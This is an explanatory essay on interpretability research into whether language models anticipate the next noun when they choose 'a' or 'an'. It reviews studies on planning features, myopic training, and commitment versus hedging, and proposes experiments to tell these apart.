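With 105 prompts that need "an", a recall of 80 percent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that always writes "a" from one that usually gets "an" right, but not to measure small differences between models of neighboring sizes.

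Vocabulary doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for the small models. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right article, the models above 4 billion parameters gave the intended noun more than 80 percent of the time, and the smaller ones generally more than 60 percent. The article helps a little, since "an" rules out "bookkeeper" and leaves "accountant", so these figures overstate how often a model could have predicted the noun without the article.

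Hanna and Ameisen consider two ways a partly developed mechanism could fail. The model may not activate enough features for the noun, or those features may not connect properly to the ones that promote "an". Counting active features tests only for the first problem. The counts suggest that the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fail at least partly because they don't represent the noun strongly enough. The 14-billion-parameter model activates many features for the noun even when it is wrong, so its remaining errors probably have other causes, such as a weak connection to "an" or a competing noun that takes "a".

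The link between features and correct answers could also reflect the difficulty of the prompts. A vague description may both activate fewer noun features and make "an" less likely, so the missing features may not be the whole cause of the error. Comparisons between model sizes are also harder to interpret because each layer has its own transcoder. A model with more layers has more opportunities to represent the same noun, and its count may rise for that reason alone.

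The size at which a model succeeds also depends on its training. Base models have about the same recall of "a" as instruction-tuned models, but consistently higher recall of "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The instruction-tuned model of that size never chose "an", so its base version must have done so at least occasionally. But Maar and colleagues find that instruction-tuned models usually score higher on their planning metrics, most of which concern rhyme. So neither 14 billion parameters nor instruction tuning is a general requirement for looking ahead.

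### What GPT-2's guesses on ordinary text can show

GPT-2 Large ranked "an" first only about 1,500 times in a sample of 10 million tokens where "an" occurred about 12,000 times. These counts alone are not enough to conclude that the model failed to anticipate seven out of every eight cases.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. When it gives "an" a probability of 5 percent, for example, "an" should follow in about 5 percent of cases. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gives "an" at position *i*, the two counts of interest are

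$$\text{expected occurrences} = \sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{times ranked first} = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\text{"an" is the most probable token at } i\big].$$

Suppose the sample contained 240,000 positions where "an" had a 5 percent chance of coming next, and "an" had no chance anywhere else. "An" would then occur about 12,000 times, but a perfectly calibrated model would correctly never rank it first, because something else, such as "the" or "a", would be more probable at each of those positions.

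In ordinary text, the word after "She bought" could be "the", "some", "two" or an indefinite article, which could precede hundreds of nouns. Even where an indefinite article is certain, "a" is the best guess if the following word starts with a consonant in 60 percent of plausible continuations. A model's top guess could therefore miss every "an" in such places, even if its probabilities were exactly right.

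The count also does not show whether the 1,500 guesses were correct. If all of them were, recall would be 12.5 percent. Comparing that figure with the recall of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model would still be misleading, because Hanna and Ameisen designed their prompts to make an article and a particular noun likely.

Adding up the probabilities GPT-2 gave to "an" would show whether it underestimates the word overall. A total well below 12,000 would mean that it does. But a total of exactly 12,000 wouldn't show that it anticipates anything, since a model could reach that total by giving "an" the same 0.12 percent at every position. A more useful test would take only the places where people wrote "a" or "an" and compute

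$$q_i = \frac{P_i(\text{an})}{P_i(\text{a}) + P_i(\text{an})}.$$

If *q* predicted the actual article much better than a constant guess, the model would have information about which article fits the context. The model might still represent a particular noun, or it might only have learned that certain phrases usually continue with "an".

### Why training should favor looking one word ahead

Ordinary training rewards a model for representing "accountant" at "is", because this helps it predict the next word, "an". Once the model has written "an", attention can retrieve the same representation to help predict "accountant".

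The distinction that Wu and colleagues draw makes this more precise. Pre-caching (preparing for later tokens) and breadcrumbs (current work that happens to help with later tokens) correspond to different parts of the training signal. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at token *j*, and θᵢ the model's weights as it uses them at token *i*. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

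$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_i} + \sum_{i<j} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The left sum rewards computations that help at the token where the model performs them. The right sum produces pre-caching by rewarding computations at one token that reduce errors at later ones. Wu and colleagues' "myopic" training drops the right sum. A myopic model can still use what it computed earlier, but training never rewards computations for helping at later tokens.

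They first confirmed that transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. In an artificial task, some outputs were the sum of the sines of ten earlier numbers. A two-layer model could do this well only by computing each sine in advance. In one version of the task, ordinary training brought the error down to 0.003, while myopic training left it at 1.03. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

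Language modeling depended much less on preparing for later tokens. When Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch, its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could use only the current token. The myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which reached 2.8 billion parameters. However, all the Pythia runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so some of that gap may come from the difficulty of undoing what those models had learned.

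By this account, a noun representation at the article position is a breadcrumb, because it helps predict the article immediately and so even myopic training would reward it. An "accountant" representation at "records" is different because the next token there is "is", which the model can predict without knowing the profession. If the model forms the noun that early to help choose the later article, it is pre-caching. Wu and colleagues didn't test articles, but running the accountant prompts on a myopic model would be a good way to check this. The myopic model should still learn to write "an", though perhaps without forming the noun earlier than necessary.

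### Why the ability may still arrive late

Even if ordinary training rewards this lookahead directly, Qwen-3 needs 14 billion parameters to do it reliably. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the coming word and also learn what that word requires of the words before it, which differs from task to task. Smaller models may use their limited capacity for simpler ways of reducing the loss.

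The rarity of "an" makes this plausible. It accounts for about 0.12 percent of tokens in the GPT-2 sample. Suppose, generously, that anticipation raised its probability from 20 to 80 percent every time it occurred. The model would save ln 4, or about 1.39, at each "an", but only

$$0.0012 \times 1.39 \approx 0.0017$$

per token on average. Wu and colleagues' gap between ordinary and myopic training is about 70 times as large. Anticipation would also help a little with "a", but "a" is already the default guess, so each case offers less to gain. A small model can probably find many improvements that are worth more.

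This argument applies more to activating the noun features before the article and linking them to "an" than to the features themselves, which a model needs anyway.

Teacher forcing also limits the penalty for failing to predict "an", because the training text supplies the correct article before the model predicts the next word. When a model generates its own text, a mistaken "a" stays in the text, and the model then has to write "a accountant" or switch to another noun.

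Hanna and Ameisen therefore suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might create more pressure to plan. That would depend on the reward, since one for well-written prose might penalize "a accountant", but one for solving a math problem rarely would. Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models shows no sign that later training improved the choice of "an", but it wasn't designed to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

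### One model, two strategies

A model that looks ahead in one task may not do so in another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with short Python exercises. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a component's output from the output itself.

They label a feature as planning if it promotes a later token and suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and makes the later token disappear. They call it improvisation if the feature matters only immediately before the token it promotes.

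In one exercise, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. It started its solution with "digits" and then called "sort". Features for "sort" were active before it wrote "digits", and suppressing them made it start with a different variable and fail the exercise. This is somewhat like choosing "an" to fit "accountant", since the model chooses an earlier token to prepare for a later one.

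Nainani and colleagues examined 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned model solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and couldn't assign either label to the other 36. The model seemed to switch between strategies on similar exercises, and even from one token to the next, without any clear rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned its rhyme for a couplet about a carrot, but Gemma improvised on the same couplet. It ended its line with "habit", and features for that word affected the output only immediately before the model wrote it.

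The base version of Gemma solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. In one failure, it had features for both a correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign produced the right one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. This fits the Qwen-3 results insofar as base models can also look ahead.

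Some of the planning labels are questionable, though. The procedure searches 20,000 to 30,000 active features for any that promote a later token, and common tokens such as "1" and "2" can easily match by chance. In an exercise about tetrahedral numbers, the supposed plan for "2" begins at the word "find", which appears to come from the opening of the instructions. The model has not yet read which number it must find, so the feature could hardly represent a plan for the formula. Suppressing an unrelated feature could also change the code the model writes and remove the later token. A comparison with random features would help to rule this out.

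Nainani and colleagues' definition also fits articles badly. It requires a change in at least one token between the next token and the planned one, but nothing comes between "an" and "accountant". Read literally, it would exclude articles, even though Nainani and colleagues say it works at any distance. The same behavior could therefore count as planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition but not under theirs.

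### How many articles depend on the noun?

None of these studies measured how often the choice of article in ordinary text depends on a representation of the coming word. Hanna and Ameisen chose descriptions that call for a noun, Maar and colleagues chose easy questions, and Kim and Lee kept only correct predictions. The 13 planning exercises in Gemma can't provide an estimate either, because they involve code and leave out most of the exercises that the researchers couldn't classify.

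The share of articles that depend on anticipating the next word may be fairly small. Removing planned-word features had almost no effect where "a" was correct, and "a" is much more common than "an". If the same holds in ordinary text, most articles don't depend on these features, which matter mainly for the minority that are "an". Some uses of "an" probably follow from familiar phrases or from a noun the text has already mentioned.

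A better estimate would start with a random sample of places where people wrote "a" or "an", including those the model predicts badly. Researchers could remove the features for words likely to follow the article and measure the change in the logit difference between "a" and "an". They would need to compare this with the effect of removing equally active features for unrelated words. They should also report how often the removal changes which article the model chooses, since a feature can affect the odds without changing the choice.

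Stronger models may give different results. The largest model in these experiments is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and its results cover only predictable words. Hanna and Ameisen couldn't trace circuits in comparably capable models from other families because suitable transcoders weren't available. They note that some circuits for multi-step reasoning look similar in Gemma 2 2B and the much larger Claude models, so the article mechanism plausibly carries over too. More capable models should anticipate "accountant" more easily, but they may also have learned more phrases that make "an" predictable without anticipating the noun.

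## Has the model settled on one noun, or is it hedging?

Features for "accountant" help cause a model to write "an" before that word. Either the model had already settled on "accountant" (commitment), or it was hedging and wrote "an" because the likely next words that begin with a vowel sound had more total probability than those that begin with a consonant sound. Most of the experiments used prompts with one obvious noun, for which both explanations predict the same article.

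### What would an ideal predictor do?

Suppose that only the two articles are possible. If "an" truly follows a context with probability *p* and the model gives it probability *q*, the average training loss is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. An ideal predictor therefore gives "an" its true probability, which is the total probability of every continuation *s* that begins with it:

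$$P(\text{an}\mid c)=\sum_{s\ \text{begins with "an"}}P(s\mid c).$$

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, write the same relation as an integral over whole responses. They take it to mean that training encourages a model to consider all candidate responses before setting the next token's probabilities. But the equation only describes the right output, not how a model computes it. A model could also learn that "an" follows a certain kind of sentence 45 percent of the time without representing any noun.

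Suppose a sentence about an orchard has reached the word "picked", and the next two words are an article and a noun. The probabilities in the second column are made up, and the others follow from them.

| Noun | Before the article | After "a" | After "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 35% | 0% | 78% |
| pear | 30% | 55% | 0% |
| lemon | 25% | 45% | 0% |
| orange | 10% | 0% | 22% |

"An" gets 35 + 10 = 45 percent and "a" gets 30 + 25 = 55 percent. If the model always picks the most likely next word, it writes "a", even though "apple" is the most likely noun. The probability of "pear" then rises from 30 percent to 30/55, or about 55 percent, and the model writes "a pear". The choice of article led to "pear", but a reader who saw only the output might conclude that the model had planned the noun first.

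A model that had settled on "apple" might give "an" a probability of 95 percent. Its average loss on the article would be about 1.67, compared with 0.69 for the ideal predictor, so training penalizes committing to one noun when the text leaves the choice uncertain. When one noun has 97 percent of the probability, committing to it adds almost no loss.

Adjectives complicate this. Suppose that an adjective comes before the noun in 20 percent of continuations, and that a quarter of those adjectives begin with a vowel sound. The ideal probability of "an" is then 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 41 percent. A model that put all its probability on "apple" as the noun would give "an" 85 percent, and one that put it all on "pear" would give "an" 5 percent. So the article remains somewhat uncertain even when the noun is fixed. An unexpected article also doesn't rule out the noun, because a model that has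 written "an" can still continue with "unripe pear".

### Why can't we just count the outputs?

Imagine one program that draws a noun at random from the table and then writes it with the right article, and another that draws the article first and then a noun that fits. Both write "an apple" 35 percent of the time and "a pear" 30 percent of the time, because

$$P(\text{noun})\,P(\text{article}\mid\text{noun})=P(\text{article})\,P(\text{noun}\mid\text{article}).$$

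Only the first program chooses a noun before it writes the article, but you couldn't distinguish the two programs from any number of samples.

A standard transformer can't work like the first program, because it has no internal source of randomness. Given the same text, it computes the same state every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, and chance enters only at the sampling step. The model therefore can't settle on "apple" in 35 runs out of 100 and on "pear" in 30 others. If it commits to a noun before sampling, it must favor the same noun every time, which would push the probability of "an" close to 0 or 100 percent. The probabilities are thus more informative than the samples. If a model gives "an" 45 percent in the orchard sentence, it probably hasn't committed to a noun, unless it is also very unsure about adjectives.

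Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, argue that this arrangement makes open-ended writing harder. To produce varied text by sampling, a model has to work through many possible plans at once and combine them into one set of token probabilities. Picking one plan at random and computing the next token for that plan alone would be easier. In one of their tasks, which works like a pun, the model has learned a network of parents and children and has to write two siblings followed by their parent. It therefore needs to choose the parent before it writes the siblings.

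Nagarajan and colleagues also trained models with a random string at the start of each example. These models produced varied and original answers even with greedy decoding, and did about as well as models that relied on ordinary sampling. The researchers conjecture that the random string lets the model fix one plan before it starts to write.

If they are right, an incidental detail in an ordinary prompt could conceivably play the same role. A model might lean towards "apple" when the person in the orchard is called Mia and towards "pear" when she is called Ruth. Changing only the name across many prompts would test this. A hedging model would give "an" a probability of about 45 percent each time, while a model that commits to one noun would give it a high probability for some names and a low one for others, even if the average was still 45 percent. There is no evidence yet that models commit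 in this way without special training.

### What does each view predict?

The table applies both views to the orchard sentence, again with no adjectives except where it mentions one.

| Test | If the model has settled on "apple" | If the model is hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Read the probability of "an" after "picked" | Close to 100% | 45% |
| Force the article "a" | "Apple" anyway, or "a ripe apple" | "Pear" or "lemon" |
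| Look at the features active at "picked" | Mostly "apple" | All four nouns, roughly in proportion |
| Remove the "pear" features | Almost no change | "An" rises to 64% |

The last figure comes from removing the 30 percent for "pear" and rescaling the rest, so that "an" has 45 of the remaining 70 points. If removing a noun that isn't the model's top choice changes the article, the model was giving that noun some weight.

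The third test has two weaknesses. Probes sometimes find information that a model doesn't use, so features for "pear" could be active without affecting the article. A hedging model could also lack noun features, if it had learned only how often each article follows similar text.

Existing feature searches don't settle the question either. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic rule looks only for features of the one noun the description calls for. On the prompt about financial records, it would find features for "accountant" but miss those for "bookkeeper", however active they were.

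Kim and Lee's Future Lens maps have a similar limitation, because they are trained to match the model's prediction *after* the article. In the orchard sentence, a model about to write "a" will then predict "pear" and "lemon", so an accurate map should decode those two and leave out "apple", even though it is the most likely noun. Their filter also left few sentences in which competing nouns had similar probabilities.

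### What happens after the wrong article?

Hanna and Ameisen ran a version of the second test. They gave Qwen-3 models a description followed by the wrong article, as in "Someone who handles financial records is a", and checked whether the next word was still the intended noun. The best models wrote the intended noun in 30 to 40 percent of cases. Chance would be close to zero, since a model could write any word. The successes included both nouns that take "a" and nouns that take "an".

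Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models sometimes plan so strongly for a word that they write it even when it conflicts with the article, as we would expect if they had settled on that word. But the models above 4 billion parameters gave the intended noun more than 80 percent of the time after the right article, and in at least half of those cases the wrong article led them to write something else next.

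The test scores only the next token, which makes the result harder to interpret. A model that continued with "a certified accountant" would have kept its noun and avoided the grammatical error, but would still be scored as a failure. The true share of nouns kept after a wrong article could therefore be well above 40 percent. Letting the models write a few more words would show how often they keep the noun this way.

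Does a noun that survives show commitment? It could also show that the model is weak at grammar. After reading an article, an ideal predictor updates the probability of each noun according to

$$P(\text{noun}\mid c,\text{"a"})\ \propto\ P(\text{noun}\mid c)\,P(\text{"a"}\mid\text{noun}).$$

Suppose the description makes "accountant" 97 percent likely and "bookkeeper" 3 percent likely, and the article is "a". If a model assigns a 1 percent chance to the wrong article, the two products are 0.97 × 0.01 and 0.03 × 0.99, so "bookkeeper" is about three times as likely as "accountant". If a model assigns the error a 5 percent chance, "accountant" is more likely, at 63 percent. Both models gave the nouns the same probabilities before the article and differ only in the probability they give to a mismatch.

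A noun can also remain the most likely next word after the wrong article because it has no good alternative. Many of the descriptions were of concrete objects, and a clear description of an umbrella leaves few other words that fit. Even a model that weighs every possibility correctly might give "umbrella" a higher probability than any other word after "a".

The description is still in the text when the model predicts the noun, so the model could infer "accountant" again from "financial records". The noun would then appear after the wrong article whether or not the model had represented it earlier. One could test this by setting the "accountant" features to zero at "is", supplying the wrong article, and checking whether the noun still follows. If it does, it didn't depend on the earlier representation.

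### Small models keep the number and large ones change it

The same test with "is" and "are" makes weak grammar a more likely explanation. After the wrong verb, small models still gave the right number of animals almost every time, while the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed the number to fit the verb.

Keeping the planned word is not a sign of commitment, since the small models do it most. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters fail to write "is" when the answer is 1, so whatever they represent about the number before the verb has little influence on which verb they choose. The base models, which never become good at choosing "is", also give the right number after the wrong verb, even though the two don't agree.

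The large models' behavior doesn't show that they were hedging either. When 4 dogs are left and the text says "there is", no number can follow that is both correct and grammatical. The large models tended to produce a number that was grammatical but wrong, and they could still have been certain of "4" before the verb appeared.

This weakens the case that the article results show commitment to one noun. In the article test, though, the models that keep the noun most often score only 30 to 40 percent, far below the near-perfect score for numbers. That could be because a description usually allows another noun, whereas a subtraction has one answer.

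### Do models keep several answers open?

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, give some of the best evidence that a model can promote several nouns at once. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct list three answers to questions with many right answers, such as naming cities in a country. At the last token before each answer, they applied the model's unembedding to the output of every attention and MLP layer to see which words each layer promoted.

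From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raised the logits of all three cities, so the model was already promoting the second and third before it wrote the first. From about layer 28, attention and MLPs lowered the logits of any cities the model had already written.

This is close to what hedging would require at "picked", where "apple", "pear" and "lemon" would all receive support. But a model that has to name one fruit doesn't need to keep the other candidates, as it would if it had to list three cities. Yan and Jia also kept only cases where all three answers were correct, which left 122 of 168 countries for Llama but only about an eighth of the artists whose songs it had to list. The result therefore describes facts that the models recall well.

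In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to give one path between two points in a network, using a list of its connections in random order. Every network had two correct paths and one decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. The researchers examined whether, when a model gave one correct path, its computations on the prompt also contained information about the other.

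They used a neural network to compress the model's states on the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, and did the same for the unused correct path and the decoy. They then calculated the mutual information between the codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The table shows the ratio of information about the unused correct path to information about the decoy, for models trained normally and models trained to predict several tokens at once. A ratio of 1 would mean the prompt states carried no more information about the unused path than about the decoy.

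| Training | Ratio, short paths | Correct answers | Ratio, long paths | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Every ratio is above 1, so the models hadn't discarded the correct path they didn't use. The effect is strong for short paths, with two intermediate points, and much weaker for long paths, with four. An article and its noun are more like the short paths.

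There are reasons to be careful about applying this to nouns. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained these models only to find paths, and the prompt included the connections that make up both paths, so the models didn't have to generate the alternatives themselves. The measure is an average over many networks and doesn't describe any single one. It also covers the states at every prompt token in all layers but the last, so a model could process both paths in its early layers, choose one by the end, and still get a high ratio. And since the researchers didn't intervene on the states, the information about the unused path may have had no effect on the output.

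Models show a similar mixture when a sentence has two possible readings. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest one grammatical structure but also allow another. They found that most of the active features that influenced the continuation fit one reading but some fit the other, and concluded that the models give weight to both readings at once. The equivalent for nouns would be strong "apple" features alongside weaker "pear" features. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it wrote its rhyming line.

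### Do models commit early and never reconsider?

Jacopin argues that small models commit to an answer in their early layers and that no later layer corrects it, even when it is wrong. Some of the evidence comes from factual questions. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, Jacopin replaced the states at the words that name the subject with states from a question about a different subject. Doing this in the first four layers changed 22.5 percent of the tested predictions, while doing it in the last four changed none of 596.

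This shows that the model no longer depends on the subject's own tokens by the last four layers, as we would expect if attention had already copied the relevant information to the final token. The final token's state could still contain several possible answers, which the test wouldn't detect.

After redirecting a rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin added a contradictory feature to the last few layers at up to twice the strength used for the redirection, but the output didn't change back. This is better evidence that a decision becomes hard to reverse within a single run of the model. But Jacopin acknowledges that this resistance may be a general property of transformers, because each layer adds to the residual stream and later layers tend to refine what is already there. The redirected rhymes also weren't certain, since the new word had a probability of only about 52 percent in the best case in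 Gemma.

The finding applies only partly to articles, because the rhyme word in these experiments was the next token, whereas the next token after "picked" is "a" or "an", not the noun. A model could settle firmly on "a" by its last layers because "pear" and "lemon" together outweigh "apple", while still hedging between nouns. Once the article is in the text, the model runs again and can change its noun predictions, as the Qwen-3 models often seem to do after a wrong article.

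In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) appear to offer stronger evidence for commitment. They use "superposition" to mean that one state represents several possible continuations, which is different from storing many features in overlapping directions. They studied a method that gives the model an average of token embeddings, weighted by probability, at each reasoning step instead of a single chosen token. In QwQ-32B, the resulting states were almost identical to those from the single most probable token, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. They conclude that ordinary pretrained models collapse such a mixture to one interpretation within the first few layers.

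But in most of these mixtures, one token had nearly all the weight. Their average entropy, a measure of how spread out the weights are, was 0.18. Two tokens with weights of about 95.5 and 4.5 percent would have that entropy, while an even mixture of two would have 0.69. It is therefore unsurprising that the model treats such an input like its main token.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found that the predictions of pretrained models become much more certain in the last layers, which they describe as committing to a token. Here, that token would be the article. Their experiments show that a model may not use several words mixed together in its input, but they don't test whether it can weigh several nouns inferred from ordinary text. A model must do that in some form whenever it gives accurate probabilities. Small models they trained from scratch on a path-finding task did represent several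 possible next steps at once, so the architecture allows this.

### Can the plan change as the model writes?

Yan and colleagues think that a model's predictions about the rest of its response are often wrong at first and improve as it writes. They suggest this happens because a prompt written by a person differs slightly from text the model would produce, so the model starts with uncertain, general predictions about how to continue. As it adds its own words, the context becomes more like text it would produce, and its plan stabilizes.

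In one experiment, the researchers tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct each write 69 lists of 60 human heights. They then used the models' internal states to predict the values eight tokens later. As the lists grew longer, the states explained more of the variation, reaching nearly 80 percent for Llama and almost 100 percent for Qwen.

A stable plan could produce this result, but so could a list that had become repetitive, especially since the models always chose the most likely next token. When a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, the later numbers can be predictable even if the model hasn't planned them. Each regression also had thousands of inputs and only 69 lists to fit, which makes a good fit easier to get, although the method penalizes using many inputs.

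In the second experiment, the models continued a list of random numbers drawn around a fixed average. When that average was 10, Llama's first number averaged about −2 after a genuinely random list and about 9 after a list it had written itself. Qwen's averages were 8.5 and 10.2, and none of its differences between the two kinds of list were statistically significant. So the evidence that a model does better with its own text comes mainly from Llama.

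We can learn little about articles from these experiments, because a plan that shifts gradually over dozens of numbers can't do so between "a" and "pear", which are next to each other. The equation still applies, though. Ruling out the nouns that no longer fit after "a" can raise the probability of "pear" from 30 to 55 percent without the model abandoning an earlier plan.

### Could the answer lie in between?

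A model might favor the likeliest noun more than it should without ignoring the others. One simple way to describe this is to raise each noun's probability to a power β before adding up the totals:

$$P(\text{an})=\frac{\sum_{n\ \text{takes "an"}}p_n^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{n}p_n^{\,\beta}}.$$

β = 1 gives the ideal hedge. As β grows, the favorite noun becomes more probable, and a very large β amounts to commitment. For the four fruits, the probability of "an" is 45 percent when β is 1, 51 percent when it is 3, and 80 percent when it is 10, so a fairly mild preference for the favorite is enough to change the more likely article from "a" to "an".

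Exaggerating the model's preference for "apple" among the nouns makes "an" more likely. Sampling at a low temperature has the opposite effect in this example, because it exaggerates the article probabilities after the model has added up the nouns, when "a" is already the more likely article.

The existing evidence seems to favor the view that the model strongly prefers one noun but keeps others available, over the view that it commits fully to one. Models promote several answers when a question has several, and after a wrong article, the noun often no longer comes next. But these results come from different tasks and mostly different models, and some nouns still follow a wrong article, which is compatible with either view. No one has yet measured β, or anything like it, for articles.

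### An experiment that would decide

The most direct approach is to vary the odds of two nouns that take different articles. The prompt could be "A crate holds 70 apples and 30 pears. Without looking, Mia reached in and took out", with different numbers each time. Researchers would record the probabilities of "a" and "an" at "out", along with the activations of the "apple" and "pear" features.

Models may be poor at turning such counts into probabilities, so the experiment should use the model's own odds. Replacing the article with "the", which fits both nouns, and reading the probabilities of "apple" and "pear" after it would give a reasonable estimate. If *p* is the share for "apple" and *q* is the share of "an" among the two articles, the intermediate model above predicts

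$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b.$$

The constant *b* allows for a general preference for "a". Plotting one set of log odds against the other should give a straight line with slope β. A slope near 1 would mean hedging, and a very steep slope would mean commitment. For example, with no general preference, raising "apple" from 40 to 60 percent would raise "an" from 40 to 60 percent in a hedging model, but from 2 to 98 percent in a model with a β of 10. Likewise, the features for "apple" should gradually gain on those for "pear" in a hedging model, but abruptly replace them in a model that commits.

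Plotting each prompt separately would be important. Kim and Lee varied the first-sound component of their invented words in 30 steps, which is a good design for this experiment, but they plot an average over 500 words. If the article switched abruptly for each word, but at slightly different points, the average would still rise smoothly and look like hedging.

Naming the fruits in the prompt lets the model copy them, so a second version should leave them out. It could use the neutral questions from Maar and colleagues, such as the one about an endangered large mammal, which both "elephant" and "whale" answer. Steering the model between the two nouns at many strengths would change their odds without changing the question's wording. Pairs of nouns that take the same article would serve as a control, because steering should then change the noun but not the article.

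Removing planned-word features had almost no effect where "a" was correct. If that also holds when "apple" and "pear" are about equally likely, the model may simply compare the strength of its "apple" features with a fixed preference for "a", and give little weight to "pear". The article would then change gradually, as in hedging, but the model wouldn't be adding up the alternatives. Removing the "pear" features in these cases would test this. If "an" became more likely, the "pear" features must have been lowering its probability.

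A final variation would distinguish commitment from hedging without estimating the odds. One crate would hold 40 apples and 60 pears, and another 40 apples, 30 pears and 30 lemons. A hedging model should give "an" a probability of about 40 percent for both crates, because they have the same share of apples. A model that settles on the most likely fruit should write "a" for the first crate, which has more pears than apples, and "an" for the second, where apples are the most common.
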